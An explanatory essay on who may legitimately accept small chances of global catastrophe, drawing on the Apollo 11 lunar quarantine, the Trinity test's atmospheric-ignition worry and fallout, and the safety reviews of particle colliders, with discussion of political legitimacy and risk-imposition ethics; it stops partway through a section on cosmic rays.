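# Who has legitimate authority to accept a small chance of global catastrophe

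## What it means to have authority over a risk to everyone

Some activities carry a very small chance of a global catastrophe, an event that seriously harms people worldwide and, at the extreme, ends the human species. Risk analysts call a very unlikely but very bad outcome a tail risk, after the thin far end of a probability curve. The builders of the first nuclear weapon faced such a risk in the 1940s. Particle colliders, experiments that make viruses more dangerous, outdoor trials of ways to dim sunlight and the release of powerful AI models have since raised the same problem. Each time, a few people had to decide whether to go ahead, and their choice exposed everyone else to the risk.

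The Apollo 11 Moon landing of July 1969 is a clear example. In the early 1960s nobody knew whether the Moon harboured microbes, or what such microbes might do on Earth. In July 1964 a conference of American scientists and officials concluded that they could not rule out lunar life, and recommended strict isolation for returning crews, spacecraft and rocks. NASA, the US space agency, built a quarantine laboratory in Houston. But according to the National Academies' *A History of the Lunar Receiving Laboratory*, the capsule's design let it vent cabin air into the atmosphere at 10,000 feet. NASA's engineers considered a filter but left it out because they decided that, at 30 pounds, it was too heavy. No American aircraft carrier had a crane rated to lift the capsule in high seas with the crew inside, so the astronauts opened the hatch in the Pacific.

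The Moon was lifeless, as Scientific American notes, and nothing happened. John Rummel, who twice held the NASA post responsible for planetary protection, said that "we would have been toast" if the Apollo capsule had brought back organisms able to multiply in the sea. Deccan Herald's *Cosmic luck*, which quotes Rummel, says the likelihood of such organisms was very small and the possible consequences were huge, and that the Apollo programme "essentially accepted them on behalf of the planet".

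### Three questions about one hatch

That open hatch raises three separate questions. The first is how likely it was that something dangerous would get out, and how much harm it would have done. The second is whether a Moon landing in 1969 was worth a risk of that size. The third is who was entitled to decide for more than three and a half billion people.

How large the risk was is a question of fact, even if it is hard to answer. *The Ethics of Global Catastrophic Risk from Dual-Use Bioengineering* (Baum and Wilson, 2013) gives the usual measure of a risk's size, which is the probability of the event multiplied by the harm it would do. Whether the landing was worth the risk also depends on values, such as how much a Moon landing matters and how much caution people owe each other. Whether anyone was entitled to take the risk is a separate question, so an official who is asked "who gave you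 the right?" does not answer it by saying "the risk was negligible". Likewise, NASA's failure to ask the public does not show that the danger was large. The later discovery that the Moon is lifeless settled only how large the risk had been.

### Justification, legitimacy and legality

A decision can be good, and even lawful, when the person who made it had no legitimate authority to do so. Suppose a son sells his mother's house while she is in hospital for a month. He gets an excellent price just before the market falls and puts all the money in her account. The sale was a good decision, and she may come to think so herself, but it was her house and he had no right to sell it. Now suppose that years earlier she had signed a power of attorney, meant for paying her bills, whose wording also covers property. The sale was then lawful, but she can still complain that the decision was not his to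 make. If she had sold the house herself for a poor price, nobody could have made that complaint, though her friends might have criticized the decision.

The good price is part of the sale's justification, the reasons that make it a good sale no matter who decides on it. The power of attorney makes the sale legal. But the son lacks legitimacy, the right to make the decision on behalf of the person it affects.

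In *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999), the political philosopher A. John Simmons distinguishes a state's justification from its legitimacy. Justifying something, he argues, is largely a matter of meeting objections to it, either that some alternative would be better or that the thing is wrong in itself. A state's legitimacy is a right to impose duties on particular people and make them comply, and it has to come from the state's actual dealings with those people. For John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher whose approach Simmons defends, it comes from their free consent. Simmons compares the state to a business, which may be efficient, generous and useful to its willing customers without having a right to make you a client. A state can therefore be legitimate towards some of its subjects and not others. Similarly, an arrangement that gave NASA a right to expose Americans to a risk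 might have given it no right to expose anyone else.

Lawfulness is not enough to give a state legitimate authority. Simmons counts it among the things that make a state better, but denies that it shows any special relationship between the state and the people it governs. Global risks add another difficulty, because a country's laws draw their authority from that country and the danger extends beyond its borders. An act of Congress could make the Apollo descent legal, but it is harder to see how it could have given NASA the right to expose a fisherman in Peru to the risk.

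Popular acceptance is not enough by itself to make authority legitimate, either. Many social scientists follow Max Weber in calling a regime legitimate when its subjects believe that it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* treats this as a descriptive concept and distinguishes it from the moral one, under which a body can hold effective authority without being legitimate. Simmons objects that if the moral right rested on belief, a government could manufacture its own legitimacy by indoctrination. Apollo is a milder example of the problem. In an archival study reported by the Deccan Herald, Dagomar Degroot, an environmental historian at Georgetown University, found that NASA officials knew their quarantine would probably fail against a real lunar germ and oversold it anyway. Any public calm that rested on those assurances can hardly count as permission to take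 the risk.

Simmons traces a serious opposing view to Immanuel Kant. Kant held that people can enjoy their rights only under a common system of law, and that anyone who stays outside it threatens the rest. Everyone therefore has a duty to join, whether or not they agreed to. On this view, the argument that justifies the state also establishes its authority. Simmons replies that a duty to join some lawful society doesn't imply a duty to obey the particular one that claims authority over you. But if Kant is broadly right, a strong enough reason to run a risk might also give someone the right to run it.

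Simmons's distinction also may not apply to risk. He writes about the right to give orders, and NASA gave the fisherman no order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on authority distinguishes between being justified in coercing people, having the power to create duties for them, and having a right to rule that they must respect. Perhaps someone who merely exposes others to a risk needs only moral permission to act, rather than any of these, and good reasons might be enough for that permission.

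The best answer to this doubt comes from philosophers who study risk imposition, which means choosing to expose other people to a chance of harm. John Oberdiek holds that to impose a risk is to claim authority over another person's life, and compares it to laying traps along the paths that person might take. In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) broadly agree, but think Oberdiek has not explained what is wrong with holding such power, especially when the risk-imposer really does hold it. They explain the wrong as domination, in which one party can impose the risk unchecked and the other can't avoid, resist or contest it. One of their cases is the 2018 trial of self-driving cars in Chandler, Arizona, where a car nearly hit a ten-year-old boy and his mother complained that "They didn't ask us". Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that the company wronged even the residents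 whom no car touched.

If that is correct, the fisherman has grounds for complaint even though no microbe ever reached the Pacific. The account is also less demanding than Locke's, because a power that people can check and contest may stop being domination even if not all of them have agreed to it. Consent, expert judgement or a government's mandate might make such a power legitimate.

### Why driving is a poor guide

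Drivers endanger strangers every day, and hardly anyone thinks they need the town's permission for each trip. As Smith (2024) observes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, many philosophers accept a right not to be subjected to a risk of harm, but attempts to define that right run into well-known puzzles. A strict reading would forbid driving. Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, proposed that the right is overridden when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving roughly meets this condition, since the pedestrians whom lorries endanger also eat the food that lorries deliver.

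A global tail risk fits much less well, partly because nobody can opt out. A nervous flyer can take the train, and an anxious resident of Chandler could at least have moved, with some difficulty, to a town without the cars. The philosopher Aaron James, whose view Maheshwari and Nyholm discuss, says one way to respect people's interest in avoiding risk is to give them a suitable chance to control how much of it they face. Nobody can offer that chance when the hazard affects the whole planet's air or ocean.

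Compensation also fails for a risk to everyone. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, points out that banning useful but risky activities outright is often indefensible, and that compensation serves as the compromise. The activity continues, and the people it injures are paid. Human extinction would leave nobody to pay or be paid. A lesser catastrophe would leave survivors, but perhaps no court or insurer able to compensate them fully.

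Aviation became safe largely because investigators learned from crashes. They recover the wreckage, find the fault and change the design, and after many millions of flights the accident rate can be counted directly. No one can learn about a global catastrophe that way, and even a run of good outcomes is weaker evidence than it seems. Degroot concluded that the Apollo quarantine "looked like a success" only "because it was not needed".

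The risk also affects people not yet born, who cannot object, vote or sue. Extinction would prevent all of them from existing, and Baum and Wilson argue that this loss can matter greatly even to someone who values the distant future less than the present. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) made a deliberately crude estimate of the number of lives lost. He supposed that ten billion people would be alive at any one time, each living a hundred years, for the billion years that the Earth has left. That comes to 10<sup>17</sup> lives, ten million times the number alive at once. Kent concedes that it is hard to say whether the loss would be that of the people who will never exist or ours, for having no successors.

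This contrast with ordinary risks is partly a matter of degree. A child who lives under a flight path did not choose it either, and a laboratory leak that killed ten million people would leave many people alive to learn from the mistake and demand redress. Only extinction completely prevents people from opting out, being compensated or learning from the mistake.

### Expected deaths, estimates and bounds

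Very small probabilities are hard to grasp intuitively, so analysts often convert them into expected deaths by multiplying the probability of a disaster by the number of people it would kill. Kent did this for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. One group of physicists had argued that the chance that the collider would destroy the Earth over its ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million. The world population was then about six billion.

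0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120 expected deaths

The 120 expected deaths are an average weighted by probability, and by far the most likely number of deaths was zero. Kent calculated the average to compare the gamble with an experiment certain to kill that many people. A 2 in 100 million chance of death is about what a typical American faces from sharks in a year, and few people worry about it. But an experiment certain to kill 120 members of the public would never get permission. Kent argues that the gamble with everyone's life is at least as bad as the certain 120 deaths. The argument assumes, as is standard in risk analysis, that rational people are averse to risk and that many deaths together are at least as bad as the same number counted singly. Someone who rejects these assumptions can reject the conclusion. To bring expected deaths below one, the probability would have to be under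 about 1 in 6 billion. The calculation also leaves out any good the experiment might do, so it cannot by itself show that a risk is not worth taking, let alone who should decide.

The collider figure of 2 in 100 million was an upper bound on the risk rather than an estimate of it, so the true probability may be far lower, or zero. The physicists had reasoned that if such collisions were any more dangerous, the natural versions of them would be destroying stars at a rate that astronomers would have noticed. This argument limits how large the risk can be, provided that its physical assumptions hold, but it doesn't show how far below that limit the true risk lies. Kent thought the real risk was exactly zero if current theory was correct. The 120 is therefore an upper bound too, and it would be a mistake to report it as a forecast.

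Dismissing the bound because the true probability is probably lower would be just as much a mistake. Kent's test is to ask whether you would go ahead if you knew that the probability was equal to the bound. If you would not, the bound alone is not reassuring enough, and the case for safety needs some other support. The 1964 finding that nobody could rule out life on the Moon was neither an estimate nor a bound, so NASA had no number to test in this way.

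### Six questions for every case

The cases that follow differ in their science, decade and institutions, but the same six questions apply to all of them. The first answers are for Apollo 11 and come mostly from the National Academies history.

1. Who raised the danger? The Space Science Board, a body of outside scientists under the National Research Council, called the 1964 conference. Three weeks earlier, NASA's plans for a lunar sample building had included no quarantine against lunar organisms.

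2. Who assessed it? From 1966 an interagency committee did, with members from three government departments, the National Academy of Sciences and NASA itself. It approved the ocean landing on the reasoning that the cabin's air system would filter out any microbes on the way home. That reasoning discounted the Moon dust that the astronauts would track inside.

3. Who decided? In practice it was the Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston, the part of NASA that ran the missions. In June 1969 one of its senior managers temporarily took over the quarantine laboratory and certified it as ready, after a rehearsal that its technical staff thought far from satisfactory.

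4. By what standard? A risk acceptance criterion is a rule, ideally fixed in advance, that says how much risk is tolerable. British radiation authorities, for example, capped the yearly risk of serious harm from a nuclear waste site at 1 in 100,000, and wanted operators to keep reducing it until it fell below 1 in a million. Kent objects to the alternative, in which the answer depends on the personal standards of whichever scientists a laboratory chooses to consult. Apollo's planners had a guideline that put the preservation of human life above quarantine. They applied it to the astronauts, and planned to break isolation if one of them fell too ill for the laboratory to treat.

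5. Who was told? NASA assured the public that it could protect the planet. In the weeks after the landing, failures of containment exposed 24 workers to lunar material, and by Degroot's account, as the Deccan Herald reported it, the agency largely hid those failures.

6. Who could have stopped it? The interagency committee reopened the question of the capsule's air system in April 1968 and objected to the venting as well. By then the Houston centre had committed itself to the mission plan and could do little to change it. Congress held the money, but the one refusal in this history, by a House subcommittee in February 1966, was a refusal to pay for the quarantine laboratory. The subcommittee gave way five weeks later.

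## The Trinity test and the fear of igniting the atmosphere, 1942 to 1946

In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer led a group of about eight physicists who met at the University of California, Berkeley, to work out how to build an atomic bomb. Hans Bethe and Edward Teller, both refugees from Nazi Germany, were experts on the nuclear reactions that heat the stars. The planned bomb would get its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium's. Teller was already thinking about a larger weapon, in which the heat of a fission bomb would start fusion, the joining of light nuclei, in a tank of heavy hydrogen. That led him to ask what the same heat would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei also release energy when they fuse. If each fusion heated the surrounding air enough to cause more, the reaction might spread until it had burned the whole atmosphere.

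Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate who ran the project's Chicago laboratory and was on holiday beside a lake in Michigan. Accounts disagree about the date. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* puts his departure in July 1943, from Los Alamos, the secret bomb laboratory in New Mexico. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) puts it in the summer of 1942, from Berkeley. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because a trip in July 1943 would have come a year after Bethe had dealt with the question. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe, who was present when Teller raised the problem, agreed that the year was 1942 and recalled that Oppenheimer gave up his fears soon after he came back from seeing Compton.

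Bethe had meanwhile made his own estimate. A scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory tells a comic version of the story, in which Bethe left, came back an hour later and said "rubbish". By Bethe's own account, he found it "incredibly unlikely" that two nitrogen nuclei would fuse, and soon persuaded Teller. After Los Alamos opened in 1943, Teller asked the physicist Emil Konopinski for a fuller calculation. The two men apparently wrote it up that year as report LA-001, which historians know only from references in other documents.

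The first nuclear test, code-named Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert at 5:29 a.m. on 16 July 1945. The surviving technical report on ignition, LA-602 by Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin, is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the test, so it cannot have been the basis for going ahead. Some later writers get the order wrong. HotAir's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019), for example, says Konopinski and Teller announced their findings six months before Trinity, which wrongly implies that a finished report was available when the decision was made.

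In July 1945, Oppenheimer and General Leslie Groves, the project's commander, had only Bethe's estimates, Konopinski's wartime calculations and whatever LA-001 contained. The physicists later disagreed about how much reassurance this gave. Bethe said in 1991 that it had been "absolutely clear" before the test that the atmosphere would not ignite. But in October 1945 Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi, another of the project's leading physicists, that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions depended on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb and had a motive to make Trinity look riskier, but he was right that the experimental evidence was thin. Wiescher and Langanke point out that nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

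### How the 1946 calculation works

LA-602 probably follows much the same reasoning as the wartime work. A fire goes out if it loses heat faster than burning supplies it. In LA-602, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller asked whether air could get so hot that nitrogen fusion would supply heat faster than the air lost it. Wherever they were unsure of a number, they chose the value that made ignition more likely.

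The three physicists began with the energy released when two nitrogen nuclei fuse. The most energetic likely reaction produces a magnesium nucleus and a fast helium nucleus and releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). They assumed that every reaction released this much. They also had to guess how large a target one nitrogen nucleus presents to another, a size measured in barns. Experiments in which neutrons struck nitrogen had given peak values of about an eighth of a barn. For nitrogen striking nitrogen, they assumed two barns, as though any two nuclei that touched would fuse.

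Next they worked out the energy lost. The fast products of fusion run into other nuclei and heat them. Those nuclei pass some of the heat to electrons, and the electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. The air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes and does little to heat the air next to the explosion. The safety factor compares the two rates:

safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second

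If the factor is above one, the hot air cools and the reaction dies. The factor is well above one at low temperatures, because nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, and few move fast enough to touch. It falls as the air gets hotter, which the three physicists called the one "disquieting" feature of their result. On their pessimistic assumptions, it drops to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or roughly 116 billion degrees, which means the air would still lose 160 units of energy for every 100 that fusion supplied.

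No bomb of the time could have heated the air anywhere near that much. The reaction would need a ball of hot air about 57 metres in radius to keep going, because the fusion products would escape a smaller one before giving up their energy. A ball of that size contains about 4 × 10<sup>31</sup> nuclei, which have an average energy of 15 MeV each at a temperature of 10 MeV.

4 × 10<sup>31</sup> × 15 MeV = 6 × 10<sup>32</sup> MeV

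A kilogram of bomb material releases about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> MeV if all of it splits, so a bomb would have to split at least 1.5 million kilograms to ignite the atmosphere. The Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium (Carr 2021, *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*). Wiescher and Langanke say that a nuclear explosion heats the air to a few million degrees, tens of thousands of times cooler than the temperature at which it might ignite.

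A far larger bomb would create a bigger ball of hot air, but that ball would cool even faster, which is a further obstacle to ignition. X-rays on their way out would collide with fast electrons and take energy from them, the reverse of the effect that had won Compton his Nobel Prize.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, and that an unlimited spread was even less likely. But they could not exclude a "distant" chance that the atmosphere would burn in some more complicated way than they had modelled. They also warned that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might do worldwide harm through ground shock and radioactive contamination. They called further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

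The figure of 1.6 is a safety factor, not a probability, so it does not imply a narrow escape. A bridge that can hold 1.6 times the heaviest load that will ever cross it will stand every time, provided the engineers' figures are right. Kent, who finds the physics of LA-602 convincing, notes that the report contains no estimate of the risk and no basis for deriving one.

The further work came in the early 1950s, when physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure how nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. Nobody directly told the young experimenters why the government wanted the figures. The measurements showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory showed that no explosion can start a self-spreading nuclear detonation in the Earth's air or oceans. They calculated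 that an ocean would ignite only if it contained twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as real oceans do and a bomb of 20 million megatons set it off. The largest bomb ever exploded, a Soviet one in 1961, yielded about 50 megatons. As far as physicists can tell, the risk of ignition at Trinity was zero, though in 1945 nobody had the measurements or the later theory.

### Compton's three in a million

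The most famous number in this story first appeared in 1959, fourteen years after the test. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. By her account, he had decided to stop the project if the chance of destroying the Earth proved to be more than about three in a million. The calculated figure was slightly lower, so the work went on. (Horgan gives the number as one in three million, which is nine times smaller, but Kent and Nautilus both have three in a million.) About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so the reported limit works out as follows:

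0.000003 × 2,300,000,000 = 6,900 expected deaths

If Compton set that limit in advance, it was a lax risk acceptance criterion. Kent thinks he probably did say it, because Compton never corrected Buck in print, and he would have had good reason to if she had wrongly portrayed him as gambling with the human race. Kent infers that Compton thought the war effort could justify a risk of at most about three in a million.

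Bethe rejected the figure whenever it came up. In 1976 he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. When Kent asked him about it in 2000, through an intermediary, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head", and said that it was far too large. These explanations don't fit together very well, since one blames Buck and the other Compton. But Bethe's rejection of the figure is persuasive, because nothing in LA-602 could produce a figure like three in a million, and he recalled that Compton had never seen his calculations or Konopinski's better ones.

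Another reason for doubt, according to Nautilus, is that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, almost word for word. They include Compton's remark that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". But the memoir describes a much stricter condition than the one Buck reported. Compton writes that he and Oppenheimer agreed nobody should make the bomb without a firm conclusion that it could not explode the air or the sea. That condition is incompatible with accepting a chance of three in a million. Both of Compton's standards became public only after the war, and no known document from before the test shows anyone applying either.

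### Who knew, and who could have objected

The idea was familiar enough within the project that people joked about it. The night before the test, Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if it did, whether it would destroy the world or only New Mexico. Carr writes that Groves was annoyed but later decided the talk had calmed people's nerves. James Conant, the chemist who chaired the government's National Defense Research Committee, heard someone joke about it minutes before the explosion. The flash was longer and brighter than he expected, and his first thought was that the atmosphere had caught fire.

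Daniel Ellsberg, the former military analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, took Fermi's bets more seriously. In a 2018 interview with The Real News Network, he said Fermi had put the chance of disaster at about 10 per cent. The evidence for that figure is a second-hand quip about the odds of a miracle. Bethe, who knew Fermi well, said Fermi did not believe in the danger and offered the bet to relieve the tension.

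Ellsberg's complaint about secrecy is stronger. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he says there is no evidence that the scientists ever raised the ignition problem with civilian authorities. He also told The Real News Network that none of them had brought their fears about the bomb to Congress or the public. Taken literally, the claim about civilian authorities is too broad, since Conant was a senior civilian official. Robert Serber, a physicist who had been at the Berkeley meeting, recalled in his 1992 edition of *The Los Alamos Primer* that the question had ended up in a document that went to Washington, and that every so often somebody there noticed it and sent the question back to the scientists.

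The claim is much better supported for elected leaders. No known record shows that anyone told President Roosevelt, President Truman or Congress about the ignition question before the test. Someone may have told them in person, since people in a secret wartime project settled many things by word of mouth, but there is no sign that any elected official ever weighed the risk. Senators heard about it after the war. Time reported that Bethe told their Atomic Energy Committee that it seemed "extremely unlikely" that atomic bombs could ignite the air or the sea.

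Secrecy also left very few people in a position to object. At its peak the project employed about a thousandth of the American population, according to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), but most of the people who made Trinity possible had no idea what it was for. Groves even ruled out any test site that would displace Native Americans. Carr says he supposedly did this to avoid dealing with Harold Ickes, the cabinet secretary responsible for Native American affairs.

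By July 1945 Groves and Oppenheimer were in charge of the decision. Groves had ordered the test for July 16 so that Truman would know whether the bomb worked before he negotiated with Stalin at Potsdam. Germany had surrendered in May, so the fear of a Nazi bomb, which had persuaded Compton and Oppenheimer to continue in 1942, no longer applied. In the last 45 seconds, only a malfunction or Donald Hornig, a young chemist who had his hand on a cut-off switch in case he was ordered to abort, could have stopped the explosion.

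The clearest protest on record came in March 1946, before the next American tests, Operation Crossroads in the Pacific. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize later that year, wrote to Bethe that he worried one of the bombs, which was to explode underwater, might ignite the sea. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. He was troubled by the reasoning that would allow anyone to run "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe", which he thought would look very weak to an outsider. He also feared a public backlash against science if it later emerged that the case for safety had been flimsy. Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor at Los Alamos, forwarded the letter to Groves. It may have prompted LA-602, but nobody has shown that it did, and the report is dated three weeks after the underwater explosion.

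Ellsberg contrasts the Americans with Hitler, who he says heard about the danger in 1942 and was put off by it. The story comes from the memoirs of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister. Speer says he asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might carry on indefinitely, and got no clear answer. Hitler, he writes, was "plainly not delighted" that the Earth might turn into a glowing star under his rule, though he sometimes joked about it. Speer wrote this more than twenty years later, after serving a prison sentence for war crimes, and he had a reputation to repair. He had also asked about runaway fission, whereas Teller's concern was the fusion of nitrogen. Hitler may well have heard about such a danger, but there is no good evidence that he gave up the bomb because of it. As Nautilus explains, Germany's scientists doubted that they could finish a bomb in time to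 affect the war, and the money went to rockets instead.

### The people downwind

The physicists had also predicted a much more ordinary danger, radioactive fallout, which did occur. A nuclear explosion near the ground sucks up soil, makes it radioactive and drops it downwind. Before the test, two Los Alamos scientists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, warned of a "definite danger" that radioactive dust would fall on nearby towns and force people to leave.

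Declassified papers published by the National Security Archive (2024) show that Groves agreed to radiation monitoring and an evacuation plan largely to avoid legal trouble, but cared most about keeping the test secret. The army stationed 144 soldiers nearby with vehicles, food and water, and prepared a false press release that would have told evacuees an ammunition dump containing gas shells had blown up. Nobody warned the residents beforehand or asked whether they would accept the risk.

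Six days before the test, Oppenheimer approved a rule that the army would move people out if their total dose reached 60 to 100 roentgens, the unit of radiation exposure then in use. The daily limit was 0.1 roentgen, so the lower figure equaled 600 days' allowance. A safety plan for the project's own staff, quoted by Carr, advised that nobody should "of his own will" receive more than 5 roentgens at one time. Unlike the ranchers, the staff knew about the radiation and had some choice about how much to accept.

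About three weeks before the test, Oppenheimer wrote that he thought nobody outside the controlled area would receive a measurable dose. The explosion contaminated more than 1,100 square miles of New Mexico. A few days after the test, Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, told Groves that the dust had been "potentially a very serious hazard" over a band almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. The planners had overlooked several households, including the Ratliffs, two grandparents and their grandson, who lived near a spot so radioactive that it became known as Hot Canyon. Scientists calculated an initial level of 7 roentgens an hour at one ranch house, probably theirs. Over the following months, medical staff from Los Alamos visited the family to quietly check on them and concluded that they were healthy. The staff did not notice that a group of girls at a nearby camp had also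 been in the path of the fallout. Meanwhile, newspapers reported that an ammunition store had exploded and that nobody was hurt.

It is still unclear how many people the fallout harmed. Researchers at the National Cancer Institute estimate that it accounts for 9.7 per cent of thyroid cancers among people who lived in New Mexico in 1945, but only 0.3 per cent of all cancers in that group. An earlier study for the Centers for Disease Control found that radiation in some public areas had reached 10,000 times the level now allowed, but its researchers thought too much was unknown to say how much the radiation had harmed people.

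This was a local disaster rather than a global catastrophe, but it helps test the excuse that there was no practical way to ask anyone. Nobody could have consulted the whole world about the atmosphere during a war. But the people near the test site were few enough for the army to plan their evacuation, and officials could have warned them or moved them in advance. Officials did not warn them because doing so would have revealed the secret.

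Congress set up a compensation scheme in 1990 for people downwind of American nuclear tests but left out New Mexico, even though 28 of the state's 33 counties had received more fallout than some counties that the scheme covered. It added New Mexico in a large budget law in July 2025. People who lived there during the testing years and later developed one of the listed cancers can now claim $100,000. If they have died, as most people who were adults at the time of the test have, their families can claim instead.

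## Safety reviews of particle colliders at Brookhaven and CERN

Physicists next faced the question in peacetime and without military secrecy. By the mid-1970s Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California was running the Bevalac, an accelerator that fired atomic nuclei into a target at nearly the speed of light. Two theorists, Tsung-Dao Lee and Gian-Carlo Wick, had speculated that strongly compressed nuclei might turn into a denser, more stable kind of matter. At a conference in 1974 somebody asked what would happen if a lump of it could grow by absorbing the matter around it.

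Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, describes how the laboratory dealt with this. Bernard Harvey, an associate director, recruited a committee of seven and sat on it himself. The committee met in January 1978, about three years after the Bevalac began colliding light nuclei. After a day and a half, it agreed unanimously that the machine would not produce the dangerous matter. Its findings fill one page. When Kapusta later asked the director's office for a copy, the staff searched and found no record of it.

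### The letters of 1999

The review at Brookhaven National Laboratory was much more public, because magazine readers prompted it. The laboratory had built the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, or RHIC, which collides two beams of gold nuclei head-on to briefly recreate the hot matter of the early universe. Scientific American described the project in March 1999, and its *The Safety of Strangelets* says that worried letters "inundated" the magazine. One reader, Walter Wagner, asked whether the collider was certain to have too little energy to make a small black hole.

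The magazine printed Wagner's letter in July with a reply from Frank Wilczek, a theorist who later won the Nobel Prize. Wilczek dismissed the risk of a black hole but raised a danger that Wagner had not mentioned, a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that the collider would make particles called strangelets. He thought a disaster implausible but compared the process to ice-nine, a substance that freezes the world's oceans in a Kurt Vonnegut novel. On 18 July the *Sunday Times* of London ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth".

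That month John Marburger, Brookhaven's director, asked four physicists to collect the safety arguments in a report. He chose Wilczek, Wit Busza, Jack Sandweiss and Robert Jaffe, who chaired the panel. In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the law professor Eric Johnson quotes an interview from that summer in which Jaffe called the safety question "absurd". Jaffe explained that Marburger felt he had to take it seriously because ignoring it would have done too much damage to the laboratory's reputation.

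Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge who wrote a book on catastrophic risks, complained that every member of the panel either planned to take part in the experiments or wanted the results for his own theories. Kapusta, a nuclear theorist, defends the panel by saying that, as far as he knows, its two experimentalists had never worked in the same collaboration and its two theorists had never written a paper together. He adds that physicists relish finding fault with one another's calculations. This is a fair answer to a charge of collusion, but Posner's objection was that each member had an interest in the experiments going ahead, which could be true even if they had never worked together.

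In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999) saw "no reason to delay" starting the collider. Kent understands that the American government allowed the experiments to go ahead partly because of that report. The collider began running in 2000.

### Strangelets, black holes and vacuum decay

Protons and neutrons consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. A strangelet would be a lump of matter that also contained a third, heavier kind, the strange quark, in roughly equal numbers. Nobody has ever found one. Busza and colleagues listed four conditions for a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small pieces would have to last long enough to do harm, a collider would have to be able to make such a piece, and the piece would have to be negatively charged.

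A strangelet's charge matters because atomic nuclei are positive. A positive strangelet would repel nuclei, gather a cloud of electrons and remain harmlessly in the material where it landed. A negative one would attract a nucleus and absorb it. That would briefly make it positive, but if it was naturally negative it would soon capture electrons, turn negative again and absorb another nucleus. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) describe how the strangelet, at about a third of a billionth of a gram, would become too heavy for solid matter to support and sink to the centre of the Earth. There it might keep growing until it had consumed the planet and left a ball about 100 metres in radius.

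Physicists doubted all four conditions. Strange quarks are heavier than up and down quarks, so a strangelet should contain slightly fewer of them, which would give it a positive charge. Small strangelets should also be less stable than large ones, and a violent collision is unlikely to produce something so fragile. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) compares the chance of making a strangelet this way to that of producing an ice cube in a furnace.

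A black hole would be dangerous if it stayed in the Earth and swallowed matter faster than it lost energy. The Brookhaven panel could easily reject the idea that one would form, because it estimated that gravity in a collision of gold nuclei would be no more than 10<sup>-22</sup> of the strength needed. The question was more serious for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, because theorists had meanwhile suggested that space might have extra dimensions too small to see. If so, gravity could be much stronger at very short distances, and collisions at CERN might make microscopic black holes.

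Any microscopic black holes made in a collider should vanish at once. Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes give off radiation and shrink, and that the smallest should do so fastest, though no experiment has yet been sensitive enough to detect this radiation. Ellis and colleagues also argue from quantum mechanics that anything two colliding particles can make can decay back into such particles. A black hole could be dangerous only if it violated both principles.

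Vacuum decay would be the most destructive of the three. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, much as very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point until something disturbs it. If so, a violent enough collision might create a bubble of lower-energy space, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, including other planets and stars.

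### The cosmic-ray argument and its gap

Cosmic rays are particles from space, some with far more energy than any accelerator can give a particle. They have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years. Physicists argue that if high-energy collisions could destroy a planet, they would have done so already.

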